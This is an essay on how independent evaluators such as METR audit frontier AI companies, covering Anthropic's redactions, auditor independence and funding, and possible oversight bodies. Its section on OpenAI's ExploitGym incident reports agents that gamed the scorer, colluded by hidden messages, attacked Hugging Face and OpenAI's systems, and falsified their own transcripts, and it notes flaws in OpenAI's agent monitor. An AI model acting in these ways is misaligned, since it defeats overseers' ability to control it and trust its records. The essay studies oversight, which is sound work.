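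METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. The company offered METR measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR relied on these records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

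Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The news agency AP (2026) described development as around twice as fast as a year ago, but omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

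The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR's main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it really was.

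METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour can still have to wait for the training run.

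### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used its right of redaction on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it was withholding confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The following comparison draws on Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's accounts.

| Evidence | What the public received |
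|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Growth estimates and their uncertainty |
| Interviews and staff polls | Selected remarks and the average answer |
| Key intermediate measures | Withheld |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Withheld |
| Bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration | Details withheld |
| Forecasts for a future model | Withheld |
| The split of computing power between safety and capabilities | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion |

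Even the table has gaps. METR says it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", so its independence from Anthropic matters more than usual. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

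METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. That restraint is hard to interpret, because METR also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Two versions of one estimate

Anthropic's own estimate, published in August in its public risk report, was that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more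 informative than "less than two".

The public wording was not false. Anthropic also said that it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's later figures might be consistent with the public wording. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. But a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a central estimate of 1.3, and would have had no way to learn that the company thought the factor might already have passed two.

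A rival probably could not have used the private wording to build a better model, because the phrase "just below two" describes a result and gives no method for reaching it. The commercial case for withholding it looks weak. The omission also made the company's position sound more comfortable than it was. METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the missing half-sentence bore on the most important question.

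### The request from Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic. The committee wanted the unredacted METR safety report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote in a letter that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. White gave one reason for all the redactions and did not address them individually.

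Byrne (2026) replied within hours. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse than the first, because White's reason concerned what other developers might learn. Anthropic could answer that Parliament doesn't always keep confidential documents private. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published them. White does not make this argument in the letter, and a company worried about publication could offer to let members read the report in a supervised room. Commons committees can formally demand papers,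 but they have little practical power to punish a foreign company that refuses.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else the company knows. He would have liked fewer redactions but is willing to accept them if the alternative is no assessment. That fairly describes METR's bargaining position, but a legislature that can compel evidence has a stronger one.

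### Whether the courts' reasoning carries over

Much of the BOSCO judgment does not transfer to Anthropic. The Spanish state owned its program and had no competitors, while Anthropic's research methods are among its most valuable assets. The Spanish program also decided whether particular people received money they were entitled to. METR's assessment concerns the pace of Anthropic's research, which may affect everyone but doesn't settle any individual's claim. A Houston teacher could go to court because the district was about to take away their job. It is hard to say who could bring a similar case about the pace of Anthropic's research.

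The court's reply to the security argument also depends on the kind of secret. If an outsider finds a flaw in benefit software, the government can repair it, which makes everyone safer. But if rivals learn Anthropic's method for training more capable models, Anthropic has no flaw to repair.

The rulings apply more directly when a public agency uses a frontier model to make decisions about people. The agency's instructions to the model would then be the nearest equivalent of BOSCO's code, and the state would own them. The developer's weights would belong to a company, so the Spanish court's argument about ownership would not apply to them. But an agency might fail the Houston test even if the developer published the weights, because nobody can yet reliably explain why a large language model reached a particular decision. Under the Houston judge's approach, the agency would then have to stop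 using the model for such decisions, and the developer could keep its secrets.

That remedy is attractive for safety claims too. A company that wants regulators or customers to believe that a model is safe could either show the evidence or give up the benefit of the claim. However, the remedy would do little about the METR redactions. The Houston district wanted people to accept ratings that it could not justify, whereas Anthropic withheld much of the support for an alarming conclusion that it broadly agrees with. Ignoring that conclusion because the evidence is missing would be a poor way to protect the public.

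Two parts of the courts' reasoning do carry over, at least as good practice. In Spain, the government had to say what harm would follow from releasing that particular code, rather than refer generally to intellectual property or security. White's letter would probably not meet this standard, because it applies the same sentence to forecasts, measurements and estimates that may differ greatly in how useful they would be to a rival. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the owner of the secret could not make the final decision on whether to keep it. Anthropic decides for itself what to remove, and METR can only tell readers that it removed something.

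### Secrets that would help a rival or an attacker

Anthropic has a better argument than any of the companies in these court cases. Publishing the parts missing from METR's assessment might increase the danger that METR was trying to measure, which a welfare office could not say about its risk scores. A competing lab would want exactly those parts, because estimates of algorithmic progress would show where improvements come from and an analysis of bottlenecks would show which obstacles to remove next. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

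The security argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors. Outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular case, and the company's own staff might find it hard to tell too. It is therefore more useful to ask how much secrecy the danger requires than to ask about motives, and there are several ways to disclose only part of the information.

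One option is to show the material to people who may not repeat it. Courts do this routinely with trade secrets, and METR's work at Anthropic is another example. The weakness of that arrangement is that Anthropic chose METR and no second group has checked METR's reading. A government body with secure premises and technical staff could check it. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose work with Anthropic is mentioned in White's letter, would be an obvious candidate. Each additional reader makes a leak a little more likely, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk for several outsiders and many employees.

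Redactions could also have a time limit, as the September letter on embedded evaluators proposed. This works best for security flaws. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. Once someone has verified the patches, there is little reason to keep the details of those flaws secret.

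Time limits are harder to set for research methods. If Anthropic's progress has really doubled in speed, its secrets should lose their value sooner, and a year's delay might be longer than the company needs. Evidence about research speed in October 2026 is also most useful to legislators in the following few months. A six-month delay would be a reasonable starting point for measurements of past progress. Forecasts and details of unsolved bottlenecks might need to be withheld for longer.

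A company risks much less by listing what it has withheld than by publishing it. Since the 1970s, US courts have required similar lists from federal agencies. When a requester sues for withheld documents, the agency must usually describe each one and give its legal reason for withholding it, which a judge can then test. METR has published rougher lists of this kind for some time. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had removed, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, summarized the redactions in Anthropic's public version.

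Such lists can mislead if they cover only redacted text. Another of Anthropic's reports relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, yet it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not examine whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. A company can avoid redactions by never putting the sensitive material in the report. A useful list would therefore have to cover the evidence behind each conclusion, including evidence that was never in the report.

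None of this fully answers the earlier objection from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, that an evaluator's conclusion about risk is largely a judgement and that other researchers need to see the evidence. METR supported this objection when it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. A confidential reader can confirm that the evidence exists and that METR described it honestly. But when experts disagree about what evidence means, the best way to make progress is for many of them to debate it, including some whom neither METR nor Anthropic would have picked.

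The benchmark scores that Anthropic let METR use publicly are a small example of what this can achieve. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that one unusually strong model had caused a single jump without changing the underlying pace. Mowshowitz considered this position valid until the assessment added scores for unreleased models. The additional scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look much more likely. Competitors could learn from them that Anthropic had stronger models in reserve, but not how to build them.

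## Independence and the capacity to investigate

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to decide how far to trust the people who saw it.

Independence is partly a state of mind, which nobody can inspect. But anyone can ask five questions about an investigation and usually get a factual answer:

1. Who picked the investigator?
2. Who pays for the work?
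3. Who sets its scope?
4. Who decides what the public gets to read?
5. Who can end it?

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports investigated on its own initiative, relied on its own funders, and chose its questions and what to publish. The city could withhold documents but could not stop the investigation. Hardly any outside examiner of a frontier AI company is as independent.

An investigator also needs the capacity to do the work: skills, time, money, legal support and computing power. Independence and capacity often conflict, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model learned how by working in the industry or alongside it.

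### Lessons from other kinds of audit

Raji and colleagues reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and food safety. The evidence is strongest on who picks the auditor and who pays. Car owners who can choose their emissions testing station tend to choose a lenient one, and a station that fails too many cars loses business.

Economists tested a remedy in a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and those factories then polluted less. Because the trial changed several things at once, it can't show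 how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

Other business with a client can also compromise an auditor's independence. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as audits, and Andersen approved accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Enron's fees came to about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, so an auditor can evidently go easy on a client even when it could survive without that client's fees.

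Familiarity also makes auditors lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier inspections found that inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch, and Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on compulsory rotation. METR's staff at Anthropic face the same trade-off, since they are useful largely because they work alongside the people they assess.

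The review also describes inspections by the accounting firm PwC that missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews the inspectors got. OpenAI creates a similar risk by listing which employees Apollo Research may talk to. In another study, food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

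Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also favour an oversight board like the one the US Congress created for accountants after Enron. They think an audit may be no better than the company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

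Most of these lessons come from fields where someone can check whether an answer was right. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again. Nobody can yet do the same for an estimate of the risk that a company will lose control of its models. So although a common fund would remove one source of bias from AI evaluation, it would be hard to tell how much bias remained.

### New York City's hiring law

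Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools. Employers must use an independent auditor, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

Few employers have published audits or notices. For a study released in January 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the nonprofit Data & Society had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called the absence of an audit "null compliance" because it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses.

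New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had found one breach among 32 companies it checked, but the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

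The definition of a covered tool probably weakened the law most. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this definition and don't have to report their reasoning to anyone. An employer can therefore escape the law by stating that its recruiters give the score a little less weight.

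Relying on complaints made this worse. Raji and colleagues found that complaints can be a good guide to where inspectors should look, as with nursing homes. But residents can see how the staff treat them, while a job applicant who never received the required notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

The penalties are also small compared with the risk of complying. Fines start at no more than $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations. A published audit with poor results could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in an audit.

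Raji and colleagues criticised the city's proposal for leaving unclear who would select and vet the auditor. The final rules bar auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier, but let the employer or supplier choose and pay the auditor. This may well have weakened the audits, but it does not explain why so few exist.

The comptroller's review also suggests that investigators need capacity as well as independence. The department was independent of the employers and had legal authority over them, but it missed at least 16 possible breaches that other officials found at the same companies. Illinois's audit duty for frontier developers, due in 2028, should avoid some of New York's problems because it applies to a few well-known companies. Since those companies can't comply by deciding that the law doesn't cover them, the choice of auditor will matter much more than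 it did in New York.

### Evaluators that refuse cash

METR does not accept funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. The rule about employees matters because some of them are now very rich and give heavily to AI safety causes. METR's money comes from donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street.

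METR also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Neither payment gives an AI company influence over METR. But these are two of the few public bodies with the skills to check METR's work, so a second opinion from either would be slightly less independent than it looked.

Personal connections are harder to regulate than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with staff from AI labs. Gyges quotes this disclosure and praises its candour, but argues that METR's staff would probably fail the legal independence test for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

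The organisations that set standards for evaluators are also closely connected. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that published the September letter on embedded evaluators. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member, had worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman argues that much of this field grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long worried about AI catastrophes.

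Such ties could bias an evaluator in either direction. Friendships with Anthropic's staff might make METR reluctant to criticise the company, while donors who fear a catastrophe might lead it to overestimate the risk of one. METR's blunt reviews of Anthropic's reports are evidence against the first bias but not the second. Excluding everyone with ties would leave very few people who understand how companies train frontier models. Having evaluators from outside this circle review the work, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk, would be more practical.

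### Free use of the models

Evaluators that refuse cash often accept free use of the models they study. METR says companies give it "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked whether DeepMind had paid for a recent audit, Brundage said AVERI had taken no compensation for it.

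It is reasonable not to count the credits used in testing as payment. A food inspector doesn't buy the samples, and running a test doesn't enrich anyone at METR. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, all of METR's work would become more expensive, including its work on other companies.

Donors could pay for computing instead. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, names its larger donors. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, specifically for a compute budget. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $22.7 million in October.

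Epoch has reason to be careful about disclosure. In December 2024, just after OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, Epoch revealed that OpenAI had funded it. An agreement with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

### Accenture, from Rotterdam to Anthropic

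Accenture helped build the welfare model that Lighthouse Reports exposed in Rotterdam, and it is now one of Anthropic's evaluators. This is not evidence that it will evaluate Claude badly. Accenture has said that it handed a first version to Rotterdam when its contract ended in 2018, and the city developed the model further. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work at Anthropic, and it was a separate British company at the time of the Rotterdam contract.

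Anthropic wants Faculty to attack its models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. A large consultancy can supply far more people than METR, and Accenture also knows how ordinary businesses use AI. It might also have learned something in Rotterdam about how a client can misuse a model.

The current commercial relationship is a bigger concern. Accenture became one of Anthropic's integration partners in late 2025, according to Channel Dive, so it helps other businesses adopt Anthropic's products. It also plans to have 50,000 of its staff certified in using Claude, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches 4 Role-Based Certifications And Partners With Pearson On Verified Assessment*. If Accenture reported a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product it had trained tens of thousands of its own staff to use.

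Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the standard. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture could plausibly meet the second condition. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and even if Accenture received all of it, $200 million a year would be about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue. But Enron's fees were also a tiny share of Andersen's revenue. Accenture does not appear to meet the stricter condition in the September letter, that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier company.

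The five questions make it easier to compare Accenture's position with those of other investigators. The METR column covers METR's study of the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | Lighthouse Reports in Rotterdam | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | An auditor under New York City's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the investigator? | Lighthouse Reports | OpenAI | Anthropic | The employer or the tool's supplier |
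| Who pays? | The newsroom's funders | METR's donors, with free model use from OpenAI | Anthropic | The employer or supplier |
| Who sets the scope? | The reporters | OpenAI set the dates | Details still being settled | The city's rules |
| Who decides what the public reads? | The reporters | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | No agreed standard yet | The employer must publish a summary |
| Who can end the work? | The newsroom | OpenAI could stop inviting METR | Terms not announced | The employer can choose someone else next year |

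METR is the most financially independent of the AI evaluators, but it still depends on OpenAI for access. An evaluator that refuses payment has no fee to lose, but the company can still deny it access.

### What an investigation costs

Lighthouse Reports spent two years investigating European welfare algorithms. Once it had Rotterdam's model, it needed little computing power, because a model that small can run on an ordinary laptop. The scarce resources were time, statistical skill and legal advice.

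In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave messages for one another. Some had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

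Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They couldn't read all of that in the time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of free model credits, which is two thirds of Epoch's compute grant.

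OpenAI's own inquiry was much larger. By early August its staff had used AI to scan more than 7 billion logs. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, most likely around $7 million. That is at least ten times METR's figure, though the two are not quite comparable because METR counted credits and the experts estimated the cost of running the chips. An outsider who wanted to check OpenAI's whole inquiry would need a budget on the scale of OpenAI's.

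OpenAI limited METR's report to events between June 26 and July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore explain how the agents behaved but could not determine whether managers had missed warnings. In the Robodebt scandal, officials' handling of warnings was among the most important findings.

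OpenAI also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the team back twice when it had planned only a single two-day visit, the second time to fix gaps in the data that METR had pointed out.

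Money is no longer METR's most obvious shortage. METR's *Updates* record that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would cover about ten inquiries with computing costs like OpenAI's, but leave nothing for salaries.

People are harder to find. METR lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, and six METR employees now have access at Anthropic. In the same year, METR also tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, reviewed several risk reports and gave evidence to the US Senate. Häggström's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development, and that they are struggling to keep up with companies' safety claims and with requests from companies and governments.

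Evaluators that hold companies' secrets must also be able to protect them. This year, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If a future attack on an evaluator did reach such information, companies would have a good argument for denying access to outside evaluators.

Uninvited investigators need lawyers more than secure servers. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and how the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society groups. A small group might drop an investigation after one letter, even if it would have won in court.

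### Newsrooms and rights groups

Reporters and rights groups do best on the five questions. They choose their own targets, and a company can't remove them after a critical article. They will also ask questions that specialists consider outside their field, such as what OpenAI made departing employees sign.

Newsrooms' main weakness is that they have no right to enter a private company. Even with a government program in Spain, Civio needed seven years to win access. Money is also a problem, since few newsrooms could spend $400,000 on computing for a single story. A donor could pay for that, but the money would be of little use without the company's logs.

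### Nonprofit evaluators

METR and similar groups have the skills that newsrooms lack, and they can work quickly. METR's first visit to OpenAI began on July 29, and its public report came out four weeks later.

However, a company has to invite the evaluators, and they have to stay on good enough terms for it to invite them again. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding to finance auditing on a larger scale. This would not remove the need for an invitation, since METR already does without the companies' money and still needs one. It would help groups that don't have METR's donors, provided that someone other than the companies chose which auditor to send.

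### National audit offices

Most countries have a public body that audits government spending and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit extended this work to algorithms, and in May 2022 published a review of nine that the national government used. It checked each against the same requirements for governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements. The police, for example, were not checking for bias in a system that predicted where crimes were likely to happen.

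The three passes matter almost as much as the failures, because exposés seldom report that a system works properly. The Court's nine algorithms were not a random sample, but the Court did not need to find failures to have something to publish. Officials also can't dismiss it for publishing an unwelcome result.

Local audit offices can do similar work. In 2021, two years before Lighthouse Reports published its analysis, Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the city's welfare model could produce biased results, partly because it used information about people's language skills. The reporters went much further by measuring the effect.

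These offices audit only public bodies. The Netherlands Court of Audit could ask a ministry how it uses ChatGPT and whether it tested the results, but it could not ask OpenAI how it trained the model. A review of an organisation's controls can also miss harm that the controls were not designed to catch.

### Government AI institutes

A government AI institute can employ specialists, obtain security clearances and handle secrets that a company would not show to a newspaper. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation safety and cybersecurity in nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify.

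Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour for advanced AI. Public bodies would take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors would do most of the black-box tests and the reviews of governance and security, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of staff. They call this a rough first approximation, and they studied how existing regimes work, not which ones work best. Even so, a staff of that size would be many times larger than METR's technical team.

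Political control is the main weakness. Money and expertise do not prevent it, nor do they guarantee access to companies' systems. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A minister had thus excluded the kind of fault that made Rotterdam's model notorious. The institute has also depended on companies' cooperation, and it could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

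### A standing accident investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can issue subpoenas, and it publishes what it believes caused each accident. It is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can blame the regulator. Raji and colleagues note that the NTSB has already analysed crashes of self-driving cars.

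An equivalent for AI would remove the problem that troubled METR at OpenAI. If every serious incident led to an investigation, a company could not avoid one by being less cooperative, and investigators would not need to worry about being invited back. The penalty Rotterdam suffered for its openness would mostly disappear as well.

The weakness of a body like the NTSB is that it starts work after something has gone wrong. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. The NTSB also relies on manufacturers' engineers to help interpret the evidence, and an AI investigator would probably have to do the same. An investigation would come too late for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, so the value of such a body depends on smaller incidents giving a warning first.

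Someone would also have to decide which incidents count and make companies preserve the evidence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week from the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. Meanwhile, agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. An AI accident investigator would need companies to keep logs that their agents can't alter, just as aircraft carry flight recorders that the crew can't rewrite in the air.
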